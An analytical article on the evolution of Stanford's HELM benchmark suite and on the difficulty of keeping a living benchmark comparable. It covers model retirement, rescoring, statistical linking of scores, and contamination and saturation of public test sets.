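*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) gives the count of ten for HELM Lite. Stanford's post names nine datasets, but HELM Lite uses NaturalQuestions twice, once with the relevant passage and once without.

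### HELM Lite cuts the matrix

By December 2023, Liang and colleagues considered their original benchmark comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". In HELM Lite, they removed most of the features that had made it a matrix of scenarios and metrics.

| Removed | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Altered test items, for robustness and fairness | Both scores correlated well with accuracy |
| Calibration | Many newer models did not return probabilities |
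| Tests of how well a model predicts existing text | The same, plus technical trouble with long documents |
| Two of the three draws of solved examples | Simplicity; the team hoped the overall results would stay stable |
| Ranking of search results | Very expensive to run |
| Bias and toxicity | No specific reason; HELM Lite covers only capabilities, with safety left to a separate benchmark |

The first reason is the weakest. Bommasani and colleagues had reported the same correlation a year earlier but drew the opposite conclusion. They wrote that some models still suffered large drops on altered items, and that measuring several qualities was how the team would notice these drops. The HELM Lite post gives no evidence that such exceptions had disappeared. A reader of the new leaderboard could no longer spot a drop like TNLG v2's on NarrativeQA.

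The team had less choice about calibration, though in principle it could have scored the ten open models out of 31 and left the other cells blank. It had accepted blank cells in 2022, but this time it dropped the measure for every model.

Using only one draw of examples was also risky because NaturalQuestions, where scores had depended heavily on which examples were chosen, now supplied two of the ten scenarios.

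Standardisation became harder because companies had begun to offer their best models only as chat assistants, which tended to answer at length and ignore the format of the solved examples. Liang and colleagues therefore added instructions to the prompts for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 on tasks with written answers. They used the same generic instructions for each of these models, but the models no longer received exactly the same text as the others. For open models such as Llama 2, they tested the base version, which only continues text, rather than the assistant version that most people would use.

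Even with the wrapper, a correct answer in the wrong format could lose points. Liang and colleagues defended this strictness, arguing that a program that reads a model's output needs the right format. The strictness also affected the ranking. GPT-4 Turbo came first on the medical exam questions but finished behind the older GPT-4 overall, which the team attributed to Turbo's weaker instruction following.

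HELM Lite made cuts, but it also added medicine, law and translation from five languages into English. The first principle worked here as its designers intended, because the 2022 paper had named medical text as one of its gaps and HELM Lite later filled it, at least with exam questions.

### HELM Instruct measures several qualities again

HELM Lite listed instruction following among its gaps, and two months later the team filled that gap with *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark tested four models on open-ended requests, such as explaining how to make a good campfire. Word overlap with a reference answer is useless for scoring the responses, because a good one may share almost no words with the reference.

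Raters instead scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The four sets of raters were GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and paid workers on two platforms. Each set applied every criterion to every model in all seven scenarios, so no cell was empty. Of the later leaderboards in the table, this one is the closest in form to the 2022 matrix, although its criteria did not include calibration, robustness or fairness.

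The extra criteria showed that the models had different strengths. GPT-4 had the highest average in ten of the 20 combinations of rater and criterion, and did particularly well on helpfulness and completeness. Claude v1.3 led on understandability and harmlessness, often by a narrow margin. Absolute ratings also showed where all the models fell short, which a win rate can't do. The models scored lowest on helpfulness and conciseness.

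The raters often disagreed about individual answers. With all criteria included, the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. GPT-4's ratings had correlations of 0.66 and 0.56 with those of the two groups of workers, but 0.85 and 0.90 once Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings within each scenario. A model can therefore replace human raters for comparing averages, but not for judging whether a particular answer is good. Both models used as raters were also among the four being tested.

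Four models are too few for a general leaderboard. Two human ratings of one answer cost $0.76 plus fees on one platform. The team did not use this design in its next general benchmark.

### Harder questions, fewer scenarios

Stanford CRFM (2025) introduced HELM Capabilities as its latest approach to testing general ability. The team chose one dataset for each of five abilities: MMLU-Pro for knowledge, GPQA for graduate-level reasoning, IFEval for following instructions, WildBench for dialogue and Omni-MATH for olympiad mathematics. It looked for recent, good-quality datasets that models had not yet saturated. In 2022, by contrast, the team started from a taxonomy of uses and asked which mattered to society. A dataset can now lose its place because models have become good at it, even if people still rely on the skill it tests.

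The new leaderboard's prompts contained no solved examples, and those for the two multiple-choice tests included an instruction to reason step by step. This followed a change across the field. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, the field used a mix of methods in summer 2024, but by early 2025 everyone had stopped including examples.

The team also became more lenient about format. GPQA's official prompt asks models to write "The correct answer is" followed by the answer, but models added bold type, mathematical notation or extra numbers that the official program could not read. Stanford's team rewrote the program to accept these variants. The correction is sensible, but it means HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities treated the same kind of mistake differently.

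The team replaced the mean win rate with the mean score because win rates depend on which models are compared and can be decided by tiny differences in score. Its earlier objection to averaging different metrics still applied, because WildBench's score is a rating by three language models, rescaled from 1–10 to 0–1, while GPQA's is the share of correct answers.

Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean score of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.674. Its lead came mainly from Omni-MATH, and other models scored highest on the other four scenarios. The mean covers only five scenarios, so a change of 0.025 on any one of them would have erased the lead.

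HELM Capabilities meets the principle of uniform testing better than the other two. It has no robustness, fairness or calibration scores, and its launch post has no section on what the benchmark leaves out. Uniform testing was still needed because leaderboards reported different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. For Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, the team found scores of 0.479 and 0.628 on two other leaderboards, compared with 0.639 on its own.

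HELM Long Context, six months later, did state its limits. The post names three newer benchmarks that address weaknesses in the chosen tests, and lists uses the leaderboard does not cover, such as long documents with charts. But an important limit on input length appears only in the description of the method. The team used no input longer than 128,000 tokens, although the models accept between 300,000 and 10 million, so the results are weak evidence of how the models perform at the lengths that set them apart.

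The leaderboard also scored summaries of novels by word overlap, even though the 2022 study had found a weakness in that method. Stanford CRFM says one of the newer benchmarks uses more reliable, model-based scoring.

### The HELM Arabic correction

Two of the seven benchmarks in HELM Arabic, ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA, include questions about passages of text. In version 1.0.0 of the leaderboard, a bug left these passages out of the prompts.

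Mai and colleagues fixed the bug in version 2.0.0 and reported that some scores changed slightly. In a notice dated 3 June 2026, more than five months after the launch, they link to the two code changes and warn that the results in the post are still those of version 1.0.0. These results include the score of 0.786 for Qwen3 235B, the best open model, and first place for Arabic.AI's LLM-X on six of the seven benchmarks, including MadinahQA. They do not say whether any ranks changed, so readers have to check version 2.0.0 to find out.

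Standardisation did not prevent this problem. Every model received the same faulty prompt, so the comparison looked fair, but on those questions the benchmark was measuring guessing or general knowledge instead of reading. The scores alone would not have revealed this, since a model can sometimes pick the right option without the passage. Anyone who opens the prompt, however, can see that the passage is missing. HELM publishes every prompt and response, so people outside the team can make this kind of check.

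If someone cites "0.786 on HELM Arabic" without a version number, readers can't tell whether the figure comes from before or after the fix. Launch posts can't safely replace the records. The HELM Capabilities post, for instance, lists the August 2024 version of GPT-4o among the models tested, but its ranking shows the November version.

Updates to the HELM software could also change a model's score on the same questions. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, a copy of the project's release notes, records a corrected error in how HELM counted ties in win rates and two changes to how it prompts chat models run through the Hugging Face library. Version 0.5.6 began to put prompts into each model's own chat format, and version 0.5.7 added the cue that tells the model to start its reply.

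### Maintenance mode

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, three and a half years after its release. Under Stanford CRFM's policy, volunteers maintain the software as time allows. They add no new features, and the leaderboards receive no new evaluations. The existing code and results remain public.

Volunteers still accept some contributions to the code, including fixes for serious bugs and support for notable models and scenarios. "Notable" means widely adopted, published in a peer-reviewed venue, or of significant interest to a particular community. A researcher can therefore add a new model to the software and test it, but the result will not appear on the official leaderboards.

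CRFM warns in the policy that scenarios and models may break. HELM depends on services run by other companies, which can change their interfaces or retire a model. According to the release notes, developers had already had to repair the download link for TruthfulQA, host their own copy of another scenario's data after the source failed, and delete many retired models. They also disabled a test for MATH, one of HELM Lite's ten scenarios, because of a copyright takedown. Without regular repairs, an old result may stay on the website after it has become impossible to reproduce. CRFM advises users to check that their scenarios and models work before relying on them, and points those who need active support to other frameworks.

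The only reason the policy gives for these changes is a "lack of bandwidth", which it cites for ending support for research collaborations. It does not explain why the leaderboards stopped.

### Too costly, or absorbed by others?

The loss of multi-metric measurement was partly a choice about priorities, and it came two and a half years before HELM entered maintenance mode. HELM Lite gives some support to the view that the three principles cost too much to sustain, since the team dropped one scenario explicitly because of its price and used only five of LegalBench's 162 tasks "for efficiency". But the team kept launching leaderboards after 2023, including ones for safety, Thai and Arabic. It had resources and spent them on covering more subjects, each with fewer measurements.

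The other reading is that HELM no longer needed to continue because others had adopted its approach. Stanford CRFM's front page for the project lists nine papers besides the original that used the framework, on subjects including medicine, audio and reasoning about tables. Version 0.5.5 of the software alone has 37 credited contributors and includes tests from IBM, exams in African languages and 31 new or updated scenarios for MedHELM.

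This is good evidence that the software spread, along with the practice of testing all models the same way, but much weaker evidence that the score matrix did. MedHELM kept accuracy and cost, and VHELM spread most of its qualities over separate datasets. The policy's referral to other frameworks isn't evidence for the matrix either, since a framework can run any test and its users decide what to measure.

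The cost explanation better fits what happened to HELM's second principle, multi-metric measurement, but money was not the only constraint. A larger budget could have paid for altered test items and repeated draws in HELM Lite, but it could not have restored HELM's original calibration scores for closed models, because their owners had stopped providing the necessary probabilities.

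## Why is it hard to keep all three principles while a benchmark is updated?

HELM is meant to be a *living benchmark*, one that gains new models, scenarios and metrics over time. Keeping all three principles through these updates is hard because each principle multiplies the work the others require.

If the team adds a medical scenario to fill a gap it declared in 2022, the lack of medical text, standardisation requires every model on the list to answer the new questions with the same prompt, including models tested years earlier. Multi-metric measurement also requires several answers per question. If the scenario has 1,000 items, measuring only accuracy with a single draw of solved examples takes 1,000 prompts per model. Using three draws, and testing two altered versions of each item alongside the original to measure robustness and fairness, takes 9,000. Some of the older models may no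 longer be available to test.

### A worked example

A benchmark with 30 models and 16 scenarios has 480 cells, one for each pair of model and scenario. Suppose providers withdraw ten of the models and the evaluator then adds five scenarios, which raises the total to 30 × 21 = 630 cells. The evaluator can fill all 20 × 21 = 420 cells for the remaining models, but has only the 10 × 16 = 160 old results for the withdrawn ones. The evaluator can therefore fill at most 580 cells, or 92.1%, whatever the budget.

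If ten more models are withdrawn and the next update adds ten new models and another five scenarios, the table will have 1,040 cells, and the evaluator can fill at most 890 of them, or 85.6%.

After the first update, the evaluator has three choices:

| Choice | Cells filled | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave holes | 580 of 630 | Ten models have no results on the new scenarios |
| Drop the withdrawn models | 420 of 420 | 160 earlier results disappear from the table |
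| Freeze the benchmark | 480 of 480 | The five gaps stay open |

The table is 92.1% full, and all 50 missing results are for withdrawn models on the new scenarios, which distorts any average. Suppose a withdrawn model averaged 0.70 on the 16 old scenarios. A model that is still available averages 0.75 on the same 16 but only 0.40 on the five new ones, which are harder. Its overall mean is 0.67, so it ranks below the withdrawn model even though it did better on the scenarios on which both were tested.

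*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a real case from a small study of whether models extract the same structure from a prompt each time. MiniMax-M2.1 averaged 0.96 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1, and its successor M2.7 averaged 0.70. But the two models had completed mostly different prompts, and both scored 1.00 on the only two prompts they shared.

Dropping the withdrawn models gives a full table, but it discards a third of the original results, and readers can no longer see how far newer models have improved on those ten. Dropping them can also reorder the remaining models if the ranking uses win rates.

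Freezing a benchmark keeps every old comparison intact. CRFM has in effect kept HELM's leaderboards frozen since June 2026. An evaluator can also freeze only the scenarios and keep adding models, as long as the old prompts still suit the new models. HELM's prompts stopped meeting that condition within about a year, when chat models began to ignore the format of the solved examples.

### How fast models disappear

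*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. In 2.9%, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out. For models with a known retirement date, the average gap between publication and retirement was 546 days.

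These figures count mentions, so a few popular models strongly affect them, and OpenAI's models alone account for 65.7% of mentions. The share of all models that disappear within two years may therefore differ from 41.6%. But leaderboards also concentrate on popular commercial models, so their maintainers should expect a similar rate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the nine models that MedHELM's developers tested, was retired in October 2025, three months before the MedHELM article appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The original GPT-5, which led the MedHELM leaderboard in February 2026, is due to be retired in December 2026. If the team adds a benchmark in 2027, it will probably be unable to test either model.

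Evaluators can still test an open model after a service withdraws it, but only if they have kept a copy. Sarkar tested eight open models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. One of the four, Google's Gemma 3 12B, is small enough to run on modest hardware. Few evaluators could run Mistral Large 3, another of the eight, because it has 675 billion parameters.

### What an update costs

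HELM's 4,939 runs in 2022 processed about 12.2 billion tokens, which cost $38,001 in commercial fees and took about 19,500 GPU hours. Liang and colleagues report that the providers of the commercial models supplied free credits, but a later team can't count on getting them.

Evaluating AI21 Labs' J1-Jumbo cost $10,926, while evaluating OpenAI's ada cost $169, although each model answered about 600,000 queries. BLOOM used 4,200 GPU hours, more than a fifth of the total GPU hours. Adding a scenario requires only the new runs, but changing the prompt template for the whole benchmark would mean paying to rerun everything.

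Bedi and colleagues estimate that one update of MedHELM, with nine models and 35 benchmarks, costs at most $11,739 at May 2025 prices. The jury's grading accounts for about $7,320 of this, or 62%, and the models' answers account for about $4,419. Grading cost more than answering for all nine models, though the difference was only 12 cents for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At similar prices, regrading every stored answer with a new jury would therefore cost more than collecting new answers from all nine models.

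A well-funded team could afford either bill once. But the bills recur with each update, and they grow with each added model and scenario. MedHELM's figure also covers little besides accuracy scores.

### Rescoring and rerunning

Scores can stop being comparable even if the lists of models and scenarios stay the same. How serious this is depends mainly on whether the evaluator can correct the results using the models' stored answers or has to query the models again.

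| Change | What the evaluator has to do | Possible for withdrawn models? |
|---|---|---|
| New metric for existing answers, such as toxicity | Score the stored answers | Yes |
| New judge or jury | Regrade the stored answers | Yes |
| Corrected answer key | Rescore the stored answers | Yes |
| Corrected question text | Rerun the affected items | No |
| New prompt template | Rerun everything | No |
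| New altered items, for robustness or fairness | Run the altered items | No |
| Silent change to a model | Rerun everything on one date | No |

Saving every answer, as HELM does, therefore protects a benchmark against three of these seven changes. The bug in HELM Arabic was of the more expensive kind, because passages were missing from the models' input.

M-GATE (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) is a language benchmark from the translation company RWS with more than 50 models. In one of its tasks, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three small language models judge how much of the meaning survived. When a provider retires one of these judges, the team plans to replace it with a successor from the same provider, after checking that the successor agrees with the remaining judges and with human annotators. The new panel then regrades the stored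 translations and gets its own version number. The old panel's scores stay unchanged, and no version of the leaderboard mixes scores from the two panels.

If regrading everything is too expensive, the team will regrade a sample and correct for the average difference between the panels. This is riskier because a new judge may be stricter with some models than with others, and a single correction would not account for that.

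Unannounced changes to a model are the hardest to handle. Liang and colleagues expected providers' changes to be gradual but recommended monitoring them. An evaluator can do so by sending the same few hundred items to each model every month. But an unchanged model can answer the same item differently, so a different answer does not prove that the model has changed. In Sarkar's study, repeated identical calls recovered exactly the same set of elements for only 28% of the combinations of model and prompt. The evaluator therefore has to measure this ordinary variation at the start to recognise a larger shift later.

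Maintainers who rerun models on a benchmark must also decide which result to publish. Sarkar tested some combinations more than once and compared two reasonable rules for merging the results. The choice of rule changed four of the eight rows in the ranking and moved the study's overall figure by 7 percentage points. Maintainers should therefore choose their rule in advance and date every score.

### Numbered snapshots

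The simplest remedy is to publish each version of the benchmark under its own number and never change it. HELM did this from the start. Perlitz and colleagues, for example, based most of their analysis on the 37 models in version 0.2.2, then used the seven models added in version 0.2.3 as a test.

Old results remain correct after a benchmark is updated, and a snapshot keeps them citable, but they can't be compared with new results if the test has become harder. For the current version of M-GATE, its team replaced 22 of the 100 English source sentences with harder ones because strong models had scored close together near the top.

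Readers also need to know which snapshot a score comes from, which is often missing from published scores. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that readers assume the older version by default if a developer reports testing a model before the version changed. This only works if the developer gives the test date. The publication date is a poor substitute, because developers may publish old results long after a benchmark has changed.

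### Testing on fewer items

A team that can't afford to rerun every model can shorten the test. Perlitz and colleagues resampled HELM's items and scenarios many times to see how much the ranking changed. The ranking stayed nearly the same with a tenth of the items in each scenario, and the models still fell into the same small groups with one four-hundredth.

Removing whole scenarios made the rankings much less reliable than removing items within scenarios did. A different but equally reasonable selection of 16 scenarios would probably have produced a different ranking and a different winner, and the problem grew with fewer scenarios. By this evidence, the HELM team made the riskier cut when it reduced its later general leaderboards from 16 core scenarios to ten and then five. Testing 100 items in each of 16 scenarios would have taken less computation than testing 1,000 in each of five.

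Perlitz and colleagues used their findings to design a procedure called Flash-HELM. It first tests a new model on a sample of 20 items. If the model clearly ranks low, the test ends. Otherwise the test continues with samples of 50, 200 and 1,000 items, and finally the full set. On the seven new models, Flash-HELM gave ranks close to those of the full benchmark with up to 200 times less computation.

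The savings are smallest for the best models, which need the full test, and even the full test could not reliably separate first place from second. The study also used only one scoring function per dataset, so its results don't show that small samples are enough for the other metrics, and often they would not be. HELM's calibration error sorts answers into ten bins, so a sample of 20 would leave two answers in each. A social group that appears in 5% of the items would appear in ten items of a 200-item sample, too few to compare the model's accuracy on that group with its accuracy on another.

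Sampling also cannot produce results for a withdrawn model. In the worked example, using a tenth of the items would cut the cost of the 100 new runs on available models to a tenth, but the 50 results for withdrawn models would still be missing.

### Statistical linking

Exam boards have a similar problem. This year's candidates can't sit last year's paper, but universities want to compare the two groups. The usual solution is *item response theory* (IRT), which estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question on one scale. A common version is:

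P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing the right answer. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies this version to language models.

A simplified case shows how the method connects two tests. In it, guessing is impossible (c = 0), a is 1 and every question on the old test has a difficulty of 0.

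| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn model | 73% | Not available | 1 |
| Bridge model | 73% | 50% | 1 |
| New model | Not run | 73% | 2 |

A score of 73% on the old test corresponds to an ability of 1. The bridge model took both tests and scored 50% on the new one, so the difficulty of the new questions equals its ability, which is 1. The new model scored 73% on these harder questions, so its ability is 2, and the formula predicts a score of 88% on the old test. The method can therefore rank the new model above the withdrawn model, even though they have the same raw score and never took the same test.

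The calculation depends entirely on the bridge model, so an error in its estimated ability changes the new model's rating. If the bridge model had seen the old test's answers in training and scored 88% there, its estimated ability would be 2. The new test's estimated difficulty would then be 2, and the new model's estimated ability would be 3.

The evaluator can also link the two versions by keeping some old questions in the new one, since the withdrawn model's stored answers to those questions connect it to the new scale. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a method for a changing set of questions. The method fits each period separately, then aligns the periods through the questions they share, giving more weight to those with more responses and discarding those with unstable estimates.

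*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) combines linking with sampling by selecting items that suit each model's ability. This requires fewer queries, but it is not standardised in the literal sense because different models answer different questions.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar idea to whole benchmarks. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used this formula:

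score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the IRT formula without guessing. The estimated capabilities are 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5 at high effort. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5.

The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill only 19.5% of the table. The method therefore works with far more missing scores than would have been acceptable in HELM. It still needs overlap in the benchmarks used to test different models, so the team excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

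The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A benchmark that becomes too easy isn't a problem, because newer ones can still distinguish the strongest models. However, Epoch recalculates all the values together, so an old model's value can shift slightly when other models are added, even if nobody has retested it. An ECI value therefore needs a date when it is cited.

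Epoch AI's index lacks most of what made HELM holistic. Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but it takes other scores from outside leaderboards and developers' reports, where the software and prompts differ. It acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results. The index also gives each model a single score, which leaves out speed and price as well as qualities such as fairness.

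A formula that uses a single number for each model predicts many scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it explained 71% of the variation on average. But Ho and colleagues found that it underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several Gemini models on GeoBench, which uses images. An evaluator who used the formula to fill in missing scores would get the least reliable results for specialised models, where buyers most need a real test.

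The index also depends on how its makers divide the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. It also uses only scores with documented sources and settings, which restores some of the standardisation lost in Epoch's method.

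### How many shared models does a link need?

A link between two versions of a benchmark is only as reliable as the set of models tested on both. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses such models to connect results from 2024 to 2026. One of them, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, has scores on 17 of the study's 40 tests, spread over the whole period.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined two links and found both weak. The first concerns the time horizons published by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Seven models had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1. If the new version had multiplied every result by the same factor, a model with twice another's horizon on the old version would also have twice its horizon on the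 new one. Costa estimated that it would have 2.3 times the horizon, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0 to 2.6. Correcting all the old results by one factor would therefore have introduced errors at both ends of the scale.

The second link connects MMLU with the harder MMLU-Pro through six models. Costa fitted a line whose slope would be 1 if the two tests differed only by a constant. The slope was 0.98 when he converted the scores to log-odds, as IRT does, but 1.31 when he used percentages, so how simple the link looked depended on his choice of scale.

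With so few models, Costa could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. MedHELM ranks nine models in total.

The shared models also need to cover the right range of ability. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) points out that a fixed set of linking questions may contain too few near the limit of a future model's ability. Its method extends the existing scale by generating harder questions when needed, but each extension depends on earlier estimates, so errors can accumulate.

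### Which principles each remedy protects

| Remedy | Coverage can grow | Several metrics | Same conditions for every listed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave holes | Yes | Yes, in the filled cells | No |
| Freeze a snapshot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test on fewer items | Yes | Only those that work with small samples | Yes, if every model is still available |
| Link the scores statistically | Yes | Only with a separate link for each metric | No, an estimate replaces the test |
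| Drop withdrawn models and rerun the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last option keeps all three principles, and it shortens the list of models. A team with enough money can therefore follow all three at any one time, for the models that exist then. The principles conflict when the benchmark is also supposed to keep a continuous record, as a living benchmark is.

Each metric could in principle have its own link, but this would work poorly for some metrics. Toxicity hardly varied between models in HELM's ordinary scenarios, so there would be almost no differences to align. Calibration could be linked only through models that return probabilities.

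Open models could permanently link results across benchmark versions, because nobody can withdraw weights that the evaluator has already saved. Costa recommends regularly retesting a fixed panel of them. They would also provide the probabilities needed to measure calibration. Running HELM on its ten open models took 19,500 GPU hours in 2022. Repeating the full benchmark at every update would take a lot of computing time, but running a tenth of the items would take about 1,950 hours.

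Such a panel would have worked poorly for HELM. Ten models are fewer than half of the 23 that Costa's more favourable estimate calls for. In 2022 the open models also trailed the best closed ones on every core scenario, so the link would have been weakest at the top of the ranking, among the models that most readers wanted to compare.

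## Can the tests stay public without models learning the answers?

HELM publishes every prompt and completion so that other people can find errors and reproduce its scores. Perlitz and colleagues relied on these records to study HELM's rankings, and Pozzobon and colleagues relied on them to study its toxicity scores.

Models can learn test questions and answers that are public. Keeping HELM's own records secret would have done little to prevent this, because its core scenarios came from datasets that were already public.

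### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways it happens. Developers collect training text from the web, where many test sets are stored. Some tests reuse material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. And evaluators who send questions to a company's model also give those questions to the company, which may keep them for later training. In one case the paper cites, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones.

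Saturation is the state in which the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure it by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected noise:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

Saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, n is the number of test items, and SE is the estimated error of the difference between the scores. If a test has 10,000 items and the two models score 90% and 80%, SE is 0.05, R is 2 and the index is 0.02. If the fifth-best model scores 88% instead, the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation.

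Of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. That count depends heavily on the formula, which treats 10,000 items as if they were 100 so that a few huge datasets don't dominate. With the ordinary standard error, a two-point gap on 10,000 items would be clearly real. When the researchers used the ordinary standard error instead, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% remained in the same saturation category.

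About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

Contamination inflates some models' scores, whereas the scores on a saturated test may be accurate because the models may really have mastered the task. In both cases, someone who wants to compare the best models needs new questions.

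### What HELM disclosed in 2022

Liang and colleagues listed all the evidence of contamination they knew of, but said its extent "largely remains unclear". They counted a model as contaminated if its training data included material from the same source as the test, even if it did not include the exact test items. The evidence was strong for T0++ on six of the 16 core scenarios, including IMDB and HellaSwag, because its developers had trained it on those datasets. The evidence for OpenAI's models was weak and covered six scenarios.

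The list has no entries for the models from Cohere and AI21 Labs, whose training data was undisclosed, so a model's absence does not mean that its training data was free of test material.

Information was still lacking in 2024, when Zhang and colleagues, who include two of HELM's lead authors, checked 30 developers' main models. Only nine came with enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis of the overlap. Zhang and colleagues want every developer who reports a score on a public test to release the training data or publish such an analysis.

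### Small models that memorised HELM Lite

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues deliberately trained small models on the test sets of HELM Lite's ten scenarios. They used six versions of three old models (BART, T5 and GPT-2), with 23 million to 220 million parameters. All six were smaller than any model in HELM's 2022 benchmark.

In the first of two experiments, they trained a model on one scenario's test set and tested it on all ten. In the second, they trained it on nine test sets and held back the tenth. The table compares some results of the second experiment with the best scores on HELM's leaderboard on 1 May 2025. The BART model shown has 69 million parameters.

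| Scenario | Best leaderboard model | Its score | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| MedQA | GPT-4o | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| LegalBench | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.7% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| NaturalQuestions, without the passage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenBookQA (held back) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.2% | 0.0% |

BART beat the best leaderboard model on all nine scenarios it had trained on. Its mean score over all ten was 83.7%, despite a zero on the tenth. A hypothetical model with the best leaderboard score on every scenario would have averaged 76.7%. HELM Lite's official rule, the mean win rate, offers little more protection, since a model that comes first on nine scenarios and last on the tenth gets 0.9.

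In the first experiment, the same BART model scored 89.7% on MMLU after training on its test set, but less than 3% on each of the other nine scenarios. T5-small reached 94.7% on the scenario it had trained on and averaged 4.9% on the others.

These scores are so low that they make the cheating look easier to detect than it would be in practice. A model that picked letters at random would get about 25% on OpenBookQA, so a score of zero suggests that BART was not even producing valid answers, and a few new questions would expose it. If a developer mixed test items into the training data of a capable model, that model would also do well on new questions, though not quite as well as on the test items. The experiment shows that cheating on HELM Lite takes few resources, but it is not evidence that anyone on the leaderboard did it.

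Hasan and colleagues recommend supplementing public tests with private or regularly changing ones, and developing ways to detect whether a model has seen a test before. They measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether HELM's original robustness items, which HELM Lite had dropped, would have exposed their models.

### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides evidence from four publicly released base models. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, and kept writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a coding problem.

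The study counted an item as leaked only if the full question and reference answer matched. By this rule, ERNIE had memorised 96% of HumanEval, 85% of OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base had memorised 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and less than 1% of GSM8K.

When the study marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. This adjustment is very harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. On OpenBookQA, only 14.6% of the items had not leaked, and ERNIE's adjusted score was 14.2%, so it answered about 97% of the unleaked items correctly. On GSM8K, it answered about 86% of them correctly. ERNIE may have memorised these items too without reciting them, or it may be good at such questions. The adjusted score is therefore a lower limit, and nobody can tell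 from these tests how good ERNIE is or whether it is the weakest of the four.

### What the alternatives cost

**Private tests** are the most direct protection. When researchers wrote a private equivalent of GSM8K, several families of models scored up to 13% lower on it, according to *NitiBench+* (2026), a paper on a Thai legal benchmark. However, outsiders can't check private questions. If HELM Arabic's prompts had been secret, only its developers could have noticed that some passages were missing. The same problem affects MedHELM's private datasets. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that without access to the tasks, it is harder to tell why a score changed.

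Private questions don't necessarily stay private either, because testing a closed model through its owner's interface shows the owner every prompt. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes secure hardware that would hide the prompts from the owner and the model from the evaluator. An early trial of related technology in 2024 used only five questions and an old model, GPT-2, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for a full benchmark.

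Scores also reveal information about the answers, because a developer who changes one answer and resubmits can learn from the new score whether the change was right. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) warns that a hidden set therefore loses its value gradually, even if nobody leaks it.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence of how well secrecy works. Even if it does work, secrecy can only prevent memorisation, and a private test will still saturate if models become good at the task.

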